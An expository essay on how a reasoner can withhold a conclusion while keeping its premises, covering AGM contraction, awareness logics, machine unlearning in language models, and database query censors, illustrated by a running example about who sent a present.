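Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of giving up beliefs in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. It describes an ideal reasoner with a deductively closed set of beliefs. Contraction is the operation that removes a statement from this set and changes the rest so that it no longer entails the statement. Alechina, Jago and Logan, in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, list the six basic conditions that AGM places on it:

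- **Closure.** The remaining beliefs are again deductively closed.
- **Inclusion.** Contraction adds no beliefs.
- **Vacuity.** If the agent did not hold the statement, nothing changes.
- **Success.** The agent no longer holds the statement, unless it is a logical truth.
- **Recovery.** If the agent adds the statement back, it regains every belief it had before.
- **Equivalence.** Contracting by two logically equivalent statements gives the same result.

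Closure and success together guarantee that the remaining beliefs do not lead back to the removed conclusion, which forgetting a word could not guarantee. When the recipient knew that the sender lived at number 5 if and only if the sender was Ann, forgetting the word a left the address behind. Contraction may also leave the address, but it must then remove the statement that links the address to Ann and anything else that would lead back to her.

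The success condition makes an exception for logical truths because they follow from any set of beliefs, even an empty one. If arithmetic counts as logically necessary, no contraction can remove "333 is not prime" from the mathematician's beliefs.

Sven Ove Hansson's 1994 method starts from a finite base, which makes it easier to see what the agent must give up. Hansson calls a set of base statements a kernel of a conclusion if the set entails the conclusion but would not if it lost any member. To contract by a conclusion, the agent gives up at least one member of every kernel of that conclusion.

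In the present example, a has only one kernel, {1, 2, 3}. If the recipient gives up statement 4 and keeps the rest, a still follows, so the recipient must give up at least one of the first three. Giving up any one of them is enough, because the remaining statements are all true in some world where Ann did not send the present.

### What the recipient loses

All three choices remove s, since every derivation of s uses the whole base. But the recipient can keep s as a separate belief. Adding s to the base does not create a new kernel for a, because s supports a only together with something like "if the last vase is gone, Ann sent the present", which the recipient was never told.

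Whether the recipient should keep s depends on which principle it follows for giving up beliefs. Alechina and colleagues contrast AGM with an older approach called reason maintenance. An AGM agent that gives up a belief may keep others that rested on it, as long as they are consistent with what remains, so it can keep s. A reason-maintenance agent records the justification for each belief and drops any belief that has lost all its justifications, so it must drop s.

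By contrast, the recipient can't keep both ¬b and a∨b, because together they entail a. The same choice arises for every statement χ in the original set of beliefs, because that set also contained "if χ, then Ann sent it", and the recipient can keep only one of the two. When χ is ¬b, the conditional is equivalent to a∨b.

If we again count logically equivalent statements as one, the base entails 32,768 statements, namely those true at the one world it leaves open. Each further world the recipient leaves open halves this number, because half of the remaining statements are false at that world. To give up a, the recipient must leave open at least one world in which Ann did not send the present. The smallest contraction therefore adds exactly one such world and keeps 16,384 statements.

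| Statement given up | Statements kept | Statements kept if s stays as a separate belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann or Ben sent it) | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| 2 (if Ben sent it, he posted it in Hull) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 3 (nobody posted it in Hull) | 2,048 | 4,096 |

A recipient who gives up statement 1 and keeps s knows exactly what the neighbour knows. This choice loses nothing about Ben, Hull or the vase, so the contracted recipient fails only the requirement that the base stay whole. The other two choices can also reach 16,384, but only if the recipient keeps more consequences as separate beliefs. For instance, a recipient who gives up statement 2 would also have to keep "Ann and Ben did not both send it".

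Since a is false in eight worlds, there are eight least drastic contractions. A recipient with no preference among them might keep only the statements common to all eight. Nine worlds would then be open, and 128 statements would remain. Only statement 4 of the original four would survive, and ¬b and s would both be lost. This recipient would therefore give up far more than one who chose any single contraction.

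### Who chooses the premise

AGM's conditions for rational contraction allow all of these outcomes, so something outside the logic has to pick one. Alechina and colleagues use a preference order based on reliability, in which an agent might trust what it sees more than what others tell it. The agent gives up the least trusted premise of each derivation. They rate a derivation by its weakest premise and a conclusion by its best derivation.

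Ranking the statements by reliability can conflict with counting how many are kept. Suppose the recipient examined the postmark, was told by Ben himself that he posts everything in Hull, and heard from a gossip that the sender was Ann or Ben. Statement 1 is then the least reliable, and giving it up also loses the fewest statements. But if a trustworthy aunt supplied statement 1 and statement 2 was a guess, reliability favours giving up statement 2, which leaves the recipient with half as many statements as giving up statement 1 would, whether or not s stays.

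Reliability is also an odd basis for choosing which premise to give up. An agent normally contracts its beliefs because they have turned out to be inconsistent or because it has come to doubt one of them. The recipient doubts none of its beliefs and wants to give up a premise because of what it leads to. Whichever premise it gives up, its evidence for that premise is as good as before.

If the recipient has several conclusions to withhold, their kernels may overlap, and the recipient can sometimes keep more statements by considering them together. Suppose the recipient wants to withhold a, ¬b and b∨s, whose kernels are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 4} respectively. Giving up statements 2 and 4 removes all three conclusions, as does giving up 1 and 2. But a recipient who dealt with the conclusions one at a time might give up statement 1 for a, statement 2 for ¬b and statement 4 for b∨s, leaving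 only statement 3. Finding the fewest statements whose removal takes at least one from every kernel is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

### Contraction by a simple program

Alechina and colleagues show that a simple agent can contract its beliefs quickly. Like Jago's agents, it is a program that works with literals and if-then rules. For each belief in memory, it records the rules that produced the belief and the beliefs those rules used. To contract by a belief, the program deletes it, finds the weakest premise of each rule that produced it, and contracts by that premise in the same way. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the program and the memory.

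In Jago's version of the present, which used rules of this kind, the recipient observes ¬h and has the rules "if ¬h, then ¬b", "if ¬b, then a", "if a, then s" and "if ¬b, then s". After running all its rules, it holds ¬h, ¬b, a and s. To contract by a, the program traces a back to ¬b and then to ¬h, an observation not derived from anything. It deletes all three and keeps only s. The reason-maintenance version also deletes s, because s has lost both its justifications, and this leaves the memory empty.

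The recipient wanted the opposite, to keep ¬b and ¬h. The program can't give up "Ann or Ben sent it" because it is now stored as the rule "if ¬b, then a", and contraction in this system never changes rules. What is lost depends on which information the designer stored as beliefs and which as rules.

The method satisfies every AGM condition except recovery. Alechina and colleagues give the example of an agent that holds A and B and has the rule "if A, then B". Contracting by B removes both beliefs, and adding B back does not restore A. They mention that the agent could satisfy recovery by saving a copy of its memory before each contraction and restoring it if it later relearns the removed statement. A recipient who saved such a copy would have a record of who sent the present.

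Success also guarantees less here than it does for an ideal reasoner, because it ensures only that the agent can't derive the conclusion in its own logic. That logic has one rule of inference, which applies the program's rules, and it can't reason by cases. Suppose the program contained the rules "if the paper is blue, Ann sent it" and "if the paper is not blue, Ann sent it". After a contraction by a, the agent would not hold a and could not derive it, but a reader who reasoned by cases could still infer from the two rules that Ann sent the present.

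### Forbidding the conclusion

So far the recipient has merely wanted not to know a, but people are sometimes under an obligation not to know something. At a journal that hides authors' names, a referee ought not to know who wrote the paper. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an operator O for "it ought to be that". If the recipient ought not to know a, and knowledge is deductively closed, a ban on some of the premises follows in three steps:

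1. By closure, whoever knows statements 1, 2 and 3 knows a.
2. So whoever does not know a does not know all three statements.
3. Whatever follows from something that ought to be the case ought to be the case too. So the recipient ought not to know all three statements.

The conclusion bans only knowing all three together. The recipient may know any two, and the logic doesn't determine which. If there were also a duty to know each of the three, a recipient whose knowledge is closed could not fulfil every duty.

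The first step fails in a logic without closure. If someone can know the three statements without knowing a, the ban on knowing a implies nothing about the premises. A recipient who refuses to derive a then fully complies with the ban.

Another way out is to reject the third step, which standard deontic logic builds in. That logic treats "ought" much as standard epistemic logic treats "knows", so a statement ought to be true when it is true in every ideal world. In 1967, Lennart Åqvist described a problem with this. If someone is robbing a bank, the guard ought to know it. Whatever anyone knows is true, so the third step implies that someone ought to be robbing the bank. This is a good reason to distrust the step, but rejecting it doesn't help the recipient much. If knowledge is closed, nobody can know all three premises and comply with the ban, whether or not we say there is a duty not to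 know one of them.

Journals use both remedies. Editors remove the author's name, and often phrases such as "as I showed in my earlier paper", so that the author's identity doesn't follow from what the referee reads. They also ask referees not to work out who the author is. That request makes sense only if a referee can have the clues and still not know. Referees usually need some of the clues, such as the reference list, to judge the paper.

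### Removing facts from language models

Machine unlearning researchers face the same choice. They remove certain information, such as private data, from a trained language model without training a new one from scratch. The model may stop answering questions about a fact while retaining other facts that entail it.

Under the definition in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if the fact isn't in the deductive closure of what the model retains. In the paper's example, the target is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model keeps "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" and "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross", anyone who extracts both can deduce the target. The definition requires the target to be underivable because someone other than the model may do the reasoning.

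To test it, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. They trained four models on these facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. A set of facts to remove is minimal if every removal is needed to stop the target from being derived, as in Hansson's method. For more than half of the targets, a search found between 6 and 17 such sets. They scored each method on how much of the best-matching minimal set it had removed (recall) and on how many of the other facts the model kept (accuracy).

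No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to produce the target. On Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was 0.77 once recall passed 0.8. Removing just the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did so with little loss elsewhere. Deep unlearning caused more loss because removing one fact could require removing more than ten others. Most of the loss was in related material. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but about 0.6 for family relationships.

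These models were small and the facts were invented. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used 200 real facts that the models already knew, such as who designed a particular building. They asked each altered model about related facts, collected the ones it still accepted, and gave them to a stronger model, which scored from 0 to 5 how well they supported the target. Counting the supporting facts lowered measured forgetting by at least 20% in most cases and by over 30% in more than half. One method on a Llama model scored 0.956 for removing the targets alone and 0.904 when the supporting facts were counted, but it left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged.

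Some of the support that Wei and colleagues measured is not deductive. In one case the target was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still contained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the target plausible but do not entail it. Contraction does not prevent such guesses. A recipient who has given up statement 1 still knows that the last vase is gone and that it would be gone if Ann had sent the present. Together these are some evidence that she sent it.

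Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, compare three ways of choosing what to remove from a model. They used facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels, with 100 targets for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. One target might be that Ron and Ginny are siblings, which follows from the fact that both are Arthur's children. They removed the target alone, the target with every supporting fact they had found, or the target with a selection of supporting facts that breaks every chain leading to it. For the third method, they chose the selection with the lowest total model confidence, so it tended to include the facts with the lowest confidence. This is close to the rule of giving up the least trusted premise.

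They applied five unlearning methods in each of the three ways. The trade-off is clear in the results of one method, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while also training the model on facts it should keep. "Support broken" measures how far the chains leading to the targets weakened, with a maximum of 1. "Neighbours unchanged" is the share of nearby, unrelated facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

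| Facts removed | Qwen: support broken | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma: support broken | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and selected supporting facts | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Selecting the premises kept most of the neighbouring knowledge, but on Gemma it left much of the support in place. With two of the other methods, removing all the supporting facts from Gemma reduced both the neighbouring facts and the score on a reasoning test to zero. Removing only the target, as in the first row, should leave its premises alone, yet it broke more than half of the support on Qwen, and the other four methods scored about 0.8 there. These methods seem unable to remove a conclusion without damaging the premises around it.

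More targets made the task harder. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 100 and then 200, the average score for broken support fell from 0.99 to 0.92 and then 0.73. They suggest that their search may have missed more of the supporting chains for the additional targets, in which case the selection could not have broken those chains.

In all three studies, rules or a second model decided whether the target followed from the retained facts. These studies measured what someone could deduce from a model's knowledge, which may differ from what the model itself would deduce. Other studies question the altered model directly. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used only direct questions to train models to forget facts, then asked questions that link the forgotten fact to others two or three steps away. On a Llama model, a common method scored 0.635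 for forgetting on direct questions and 0.406 on linked ones. Their own method scored 1.000 on both, and its score on retained facts fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. But they chose retained facts that offered no path back to the target, so that last score can't show whether the premises survived.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sorted their questions by form of inference. Two of the six forms are the steps by which the recipient derives a: from b→h and ¬h to ¬b, and from a∨b and ¬b to a. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method removed 72% of the model's accuracy on direct questions, but only 27% on questions of the first form and 31% on questions of the second. Another method removed 22% on direct questions, 11% on the first form and 81% on the second, so neither form was consistently harder to block. Most of these questions require the model to use the forgotten fact,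 not to derive it. For instance, to say on which continent a man held citizenship, a model has to use the forgotten fact that he was a citizen of France. A correct answer therefore suggests that the model still has the fact, but doesn't show that it rebuilt the fact from premises.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer could rebuild a forgotten conclusion from its premises in that text. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for these models to cover the written reasoning as well as the answer, and its stated aims include preventing the model from indirectly reconstructing the forgotten information in its reasoning. A model that kept all the premises but never wrote the conclusion in either place could meet that definition. It would not meet the one Wu and colleagues use, because the conclusion would still be in the deductive closure of what it knew.

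## What the gap reveals to the agent and to others

A recipient who reasons without limit about Ben, Hull and the vase might also reason about themselves. They might notice that they accept a∨b and ¬b without concluding a, and wonder why.

Some self-knowledge closes the gap. If the recipient knew that a was a withheld conclusion, they would know that it follows from four statements they take to be true, and would be one step from a itself. They can still safely think "I don't know whether Ann sent it". That doesn't reveal that a follows from what they know, since the neighbour, who never learned that the sender was Ann or Ben, can truthfully think the same.

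### Unawareness in a single set of worlds

Economists met a version of this problem when they tried to model people who fail to foresee something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who is having a house built and never imagines that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. They identify a statement F with the set of worlds where it is true. On this view every necessary truth is the same statement, the set Ω of all worlds. They place three conditions on being unaware of F:

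- An agent that is unaware of F does not know F, and does not know that it does not know F.
- No agent ever knows that it is unaware of F.
- An agent that is unaware of F is also unaware of being unaware of F.

The second condition concerns a specific F. It allows people to know that they are unaware of something or other.

Suppose an agent is unaware of F at some world, and let G be the statement "the agent is unaware of F". By the third condition, the agent is unaware of G. By the first condition, applied to G, it does not know that it does not know G. By the second condition, it knows G at no world, so "the agent does not know G" is true at every world, making it a necessary truth. The agent therefore fails to know a necessary truth. If we also assume that agents know all necessary truths, no agent can be unaware of anything.

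An unaware agent may miss some necessary truths, so it seems reasonable to drop the assumption that it knows them all. This does not solve the problem if the agent still knows everything that a known statement entails. Every statement entails every necessary truth, so an agent that misses one necessary truth knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also prove a version with a still weaker assumption, that an agent aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as "if F, then F". An agent unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything, and again knows nothing.

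The main example comes from Sherlock Holmes. On a night when a dog did not bark and a cat did not howl, Holmes infers that no intruder came, since the dog would have barked at a man and the cat would have howled at a dog. Watson infers nothing from the silence, so he leaves open whether a man, a dog or nobody came. He doesn't know that a man broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every further level, which looks like unawareness. But he is in this state only on the quiet night, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true exactly when nobody came. Watson always knows that he doesn't know that nobody came. By the model's definition, he is therefore aware of his own unawareness, which breaks the third condition.

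The theorem concerns the recipient who has lost the word a. This recipient knows that Ben either sent the present or didn't, and in these models that is the same statement as "Ann either sent it or she didn't". The theorem doesn't cover a recipient who keeps statement 1 but never infers a. Dekel and colleagues call someone unaware of a possibility when it has not occurred to them, and the possibility that Ann sent the present has occurred to anyone who believes "Ann or Ben sent it".

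Some later authors dispute how much the theorem shows. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that models with one set of worlds can represent two of them. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) points out that an agent with any real unawareness must miss a necessary truth, and concludes that assuming agents know all necessary truths cannot refute the standard model. This is a fair reply to the first version of the theorem. However, a model that keeps the three conditions must also give up the weaker assumptions in the other two versions, and a recipient could hardly reason fully about Ben, Hull and the vase without them.

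### Several sets of worlds

Dekel and colleagues trace their result to two assumptions. The first is that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of worlds where it is true, which already fails in models with awareness sets. The second is that every statement is true or false at every world. They find dropping the second just as natural, because a world as the agent pictures it should leave out whatever the agent cannot conceive.

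Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed this idea for several people, using several sets of worlds. Some sets use a richer vocabulary than others, and each world in a richer set corresponds to a coarser one in a poorer set. In the example of the present, the richer set contains the sixteen worlds described by a, b, h and s, and a poorer set contains the eight described by only b, h and s. At the actual world, the recipient considers just one world possible. It belongs to the poorer set, and in it Ben did not send the present, nobody posted it in Hull, the last vase is gone, and "Ann sent it" is neither true nor false.

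The earlier proof now fails because "the agent does not know that it is unaware of a" has no truth value at the poorer worlds, so it is no longer true everywhere. The recipient can know that Ben either sent the present or didn't without knowing the same of Ann, but has lost statements 1 and 4, as under atom-generated awareness. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) describes these models as a special case of awareness sets, in which vocabulary fixes awareness and agents know what they are aware of. *Unawareness of Theorems* uses several sets of worlds to model agents who are unaware of particular theorems but otherwise rational. These agents are closer to Yudkowsky's mathematician, who never learns whether 333 is prime.

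### Knowing that something is missing

A family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist is aware of something relevant that the doctor is not, but doesn't know what it is. Logics with atom-generated awareness can't express this, because the doctor would have to mention the missing fact to say which one it is. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, solved this by adding "for some statement x" to the logic of awareness. The doctor then explicitly knows that there is some x that the doctor is unaware of, although there is no x that the doctor explicitly knows to be missing. In the same way, one can know that somebody sent a present without knowing who.

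The recipient can explicitly know "there is something I implicitly know and am not aware of" if we add this statement to the hand-picked awareness set that contains the base and every statement built from b, h and s. The statement is true, because a is an example, so the recipient explicitly knows it. But this tells them very little. It would also be true of a neighbour who had never thought of Ann, since that neighbour implicitly knows "Ann sent it or she didn't".

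A more specific hint is more dangerous. Suppose the recipient learns that the base settles a basic question they have no answer to. They have answers to three of the four basic questions, those about Ben, Hull and the vase, so the missing answer must be about Ann. They don't know whether it is yes or no, but they know which question to work on and still hold the premises.

The quantifier's added expressive power makes the logic's validity problem undecidable, as it is in first-order logic. Halpern and Rêgo prove this by translating first-order logic with a single two-place relation into the new language. Without the quantifier, awareness logics are decidable.

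The 2006 logic also had the unwanted consequence that, under the usual assumptions, an agent always knows whether it is aware of everything. The agent is aware of the same statements at every world it considers possible, and every world has the same vocabulary, so "I am aware of everything" has the same truth value at all those worlds. A recipient who had lost the word a would therefore know that they had lost something. In the 2009 paper, Halpern and Rêgo let the vocabulary vary from world to world. The recipient can then consider possible both a world where b, h and s are the only basic statements and one where there are more, and so be unsure whether anything is missing.

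Rathke (2026) argues in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that such uncertainty is unavoidable. He assumes only that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent also knows whatever follows from any statement it knows. Suppose an agent knew that it did not know Ω. Then it would not know Ω, because whatever it knows is true. But every statement entails Ω, so the agent would also know Ω, which is a contradiction. So no agent knows that it does not know Ω.

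Rathke concludes that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything. The proof seems to support only half of this claim, that an agent cannot know that it doesn't know everything. An agent that knows Ω at every world also knows that it knows Ω, because "the agent knows Ω" is then true at every world. The result is compatible with the case of the doctor, because the doctor is missing a particular statement, while Rathke's agent fails to know a necessary truth.

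Ignorance can also come from not grasping a subject. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, count an agent as ignorant of whether φ is true if the agent has not grasped φ's topic, or if its information leaves open both a world where φ is true and one where it is false. They adapt an example of Stalnaker's about King William III of England, who could consider whether England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore ignorant of "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear one", although this is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France", of which he was not ignorant.

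By their definition, both the neighbour and a recipient who has not grasped the topic of Ann are ignorant whether Ann sent the present. The recipient is also ignorant of being ignorant, as Dekel and colleagues require of unawareness, because "the agent is ignorant whether a" has the same topic as a. The neighbour has grasped the topic and, if their knowledge obeys the standard principles, is not ignorant of being ignorant. A recipient who keeps the whole base has grasped the topic and has only one world open, so in this logic they are not ignorant whether a.

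### What more thought would bring

Lakemeyer and Levesque extend belief levels to beliefs about beliefs, which lets an agent that has done limited reasoning consider what it would believe after more. At level k, the agent knows exactly what it does and doesn't believe at that level and below. If it believes φ, it believes that it will go on believing φ. But if it doesn't believe φ at level k, it has no view on whether it would believe φ at level k+1, because finding out would take reasoning it hasn't done.

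The model does this by letting the agent treat any subset of its remaining worlds as a possible result of further thought. One of these subsets is empty, and an agent with no worlds left believes everything, so the agent can't even rule out that it will one day believe p∧¬p.

Lakemeyer and Levesque therefore tried a version in which beliefs are always consistent, so every possible result of further thought must keep at least one ordinary world, where each basic statement is either true or false but not both. They found that the agent's level 0 beliefs then reveal every logical consequence of the base. The agent believes at level 0 that it will not believe ¬ψ at level 1 exactly when ψ follows from the base.

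At level 0, the recipient of the present doesn't believe a. In the consistent version, however, they believe that they will not come to believe ¬a, because Ann is the sender in the only ordinary world that fits the base. They don't rule out coming to believe a. The neighbour, whose information settles nothing about Ann, rules out neither belief. The recipient can therefore learn who sent the present by noticing that they rule out coming to believe ¬a but not a, without combining statement 1 with ¬b. Lakemeyer and Levesque give up the consistency assumption because it makes introspection as hard as full logical reasoning. In the recipient's case, the assumption would also defeat the purpose of a low level.

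### How a refusal informs

Holmes could learn from the dog's silence because he knew when the dog would bark. A friend can learn from the recipient's silence in the same way. If the recipient follows the rule "stay silent about Ann exactly when a follows from what I know", and the friend knows this rule and asks whether Ann sent the present, the friend can infer from silence that a follows from what the recipient knows.

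| What the recipient's information implies | Reply if silent only when a follows | Reply if always silent about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sent it | silence | silence |
| Ann did not send it | "No" | silence |
| Neither | "I don't know" | silence |

Under the narrow rule, the friend can infer from silence that the answer is yes. The friend learns nothing from silence only if the recipient would also have been silent when there was nothing to hide. This is why journals that conceal authors' names conceal all of them. If they removed only famous names, a referee could infer from a missing name that the author was famous.

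Database researchers study this problem as controlled query evaluation, which *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* (2020) traces back to a 1983 paper by Sicherman and colleagues. The owner of a database writes a policy, a list of logical statements that users must not learn. A program called a censor checks each question and returns a distorted answer if the true one might violate the policy (Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov, *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, 2015). The censor can distort an answer by refusing to give it or by lying.

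Suppose that a is secret and the friend already knows that Ann or Ben sent the present. The friend asks whether Ben did. The true answer, "No", would reveal a, so the censor refuses. If it refuses only when the true answer would reveal a, the friend can reason that it would have said "Yes" if Ben had sent the present, and conclude that Ann did. A safe censor therefore has to refuse whenever either possible answer would reveal the secret. Here it must refuse even if Ben did send the present and "Yes" would be harmless.

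A lying censor would say that Ben sent it. If the friend also knows that Ben would have posted it in Hull, the censor must then lie about Hull too, and keep every later answer consistent with its earlier lies. Lying can also fail. If "Ann sent it" and "Ben sent it" are both secret and the censor denies both, a friend who knows that one of them did it will see that the censor has lied, whereas refusing to answer either question reveals nothing new. The recipient can't use such a lie in their own mind, because believing ¬a would contradict the four statements there.

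Several authors, including Biskup and Bonatti in 2004, define safety by indistinguishability. For every possible state of the database, there must be another state that violates no policy and gives the same answer to every question. The neighbour meets this standard, since all the neighbour's answers would be the same if Ann had not sent the present. A recipient who keeps the base and answers truthfully about everything they hold fails it, because they confirm both a∨b and ¬b, and no state without the secret fits both answers. So leaving a underived does not keep it secret from anyone who can combine two statements. For that, a must not be derivable from the recipient's answers taken together.

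A censor that releases as much as it safely can may still have to choose what to hold back. One such censor confirms statement 1 and refuses to say whether Ben sent the present, and another does the reverse. This is like choosing which premise to give up, except that the choice is now between answers. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids choosing by giving only the answers on which all such censors agree. If the friend could ask about any propositional statement, the censor would release only what the eight least drastic contractions have in common, which includes neither ¬b nor s. Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov warn about the danger of restricting users too much.

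The 2024 paper shows that even this cautious method meets the indistinguishability standard only for yes-or-no questions built from "and" and "there is", and fails once "or" can join such questions. A stricter method, which first keeps only what every censor releases and then answers from that alone, meets the standard in both cases. The 2020 paper finds that consulting every best censor also becomes intractable as the data grow, even for a simple description language, and that the designer can avoid this by picking one censor arbitrarily.

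### Where the filter sits

The questioner in these examples could be the recipient itself. If one part of the recipient can see when a filter acts, and knows that it acts only when *a* follows, that part can infer *a*. So a filter inside an agent has to meet the same standard as a censor, with the agent's own reasoning in the role of the user.

A filter on the recipient's answers acts too late, because the recipient has already concluded a. E therefore contains a, and the second demand fails. A filter that tests whether a follows before deciding what to block must work out the answer itself, and the secret then depends on keeping the result from the rest of the recipient.

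The ban on any step whose result contains the word a avoids the test, because it depends only on whether the word appears. It also blocks harmless steps. With only statements 1 and 2, it blocks "Ann sent it or somebody posted it in Hull", although a doesn't follow from those two. A signal that some step has been blocked is therefore weak evidence for a. A record of which step was blocked reveals much more, because it gives the recipient both a∨b and ¬b.

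If an agent removes premises by forgetting or contraction before it starts reasoning, the recipient cannot observe it withholding a conclusion as it reasons. Some censors prepare an extract of the data in this way and then answer every question truthfully from it.

The recipient may know that such a filter exists, and may know its subject if it would have removed the same kind of information whoever the sender was. They must not know that it acted because a followed. For example, they can safely remember asking the shop to remove anything about the sender, but not that the shop removed a statement because it pointed to Ann.

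The ban on the word a has a further weakness if the recipient can reason about their own beliefs. They know that statement 1 is true and that its second half, "Ben sent it", is false, so they can conclude that its first half is true. This conclusion doesn't contain the word a, but it reveals the secret to anyone who can read statement 1. It is equivalent to a, yet no list of facts about Ann's address or ink would have included it. The recipient can reach it because they still have statement 1, which they would lose by forgetting a.
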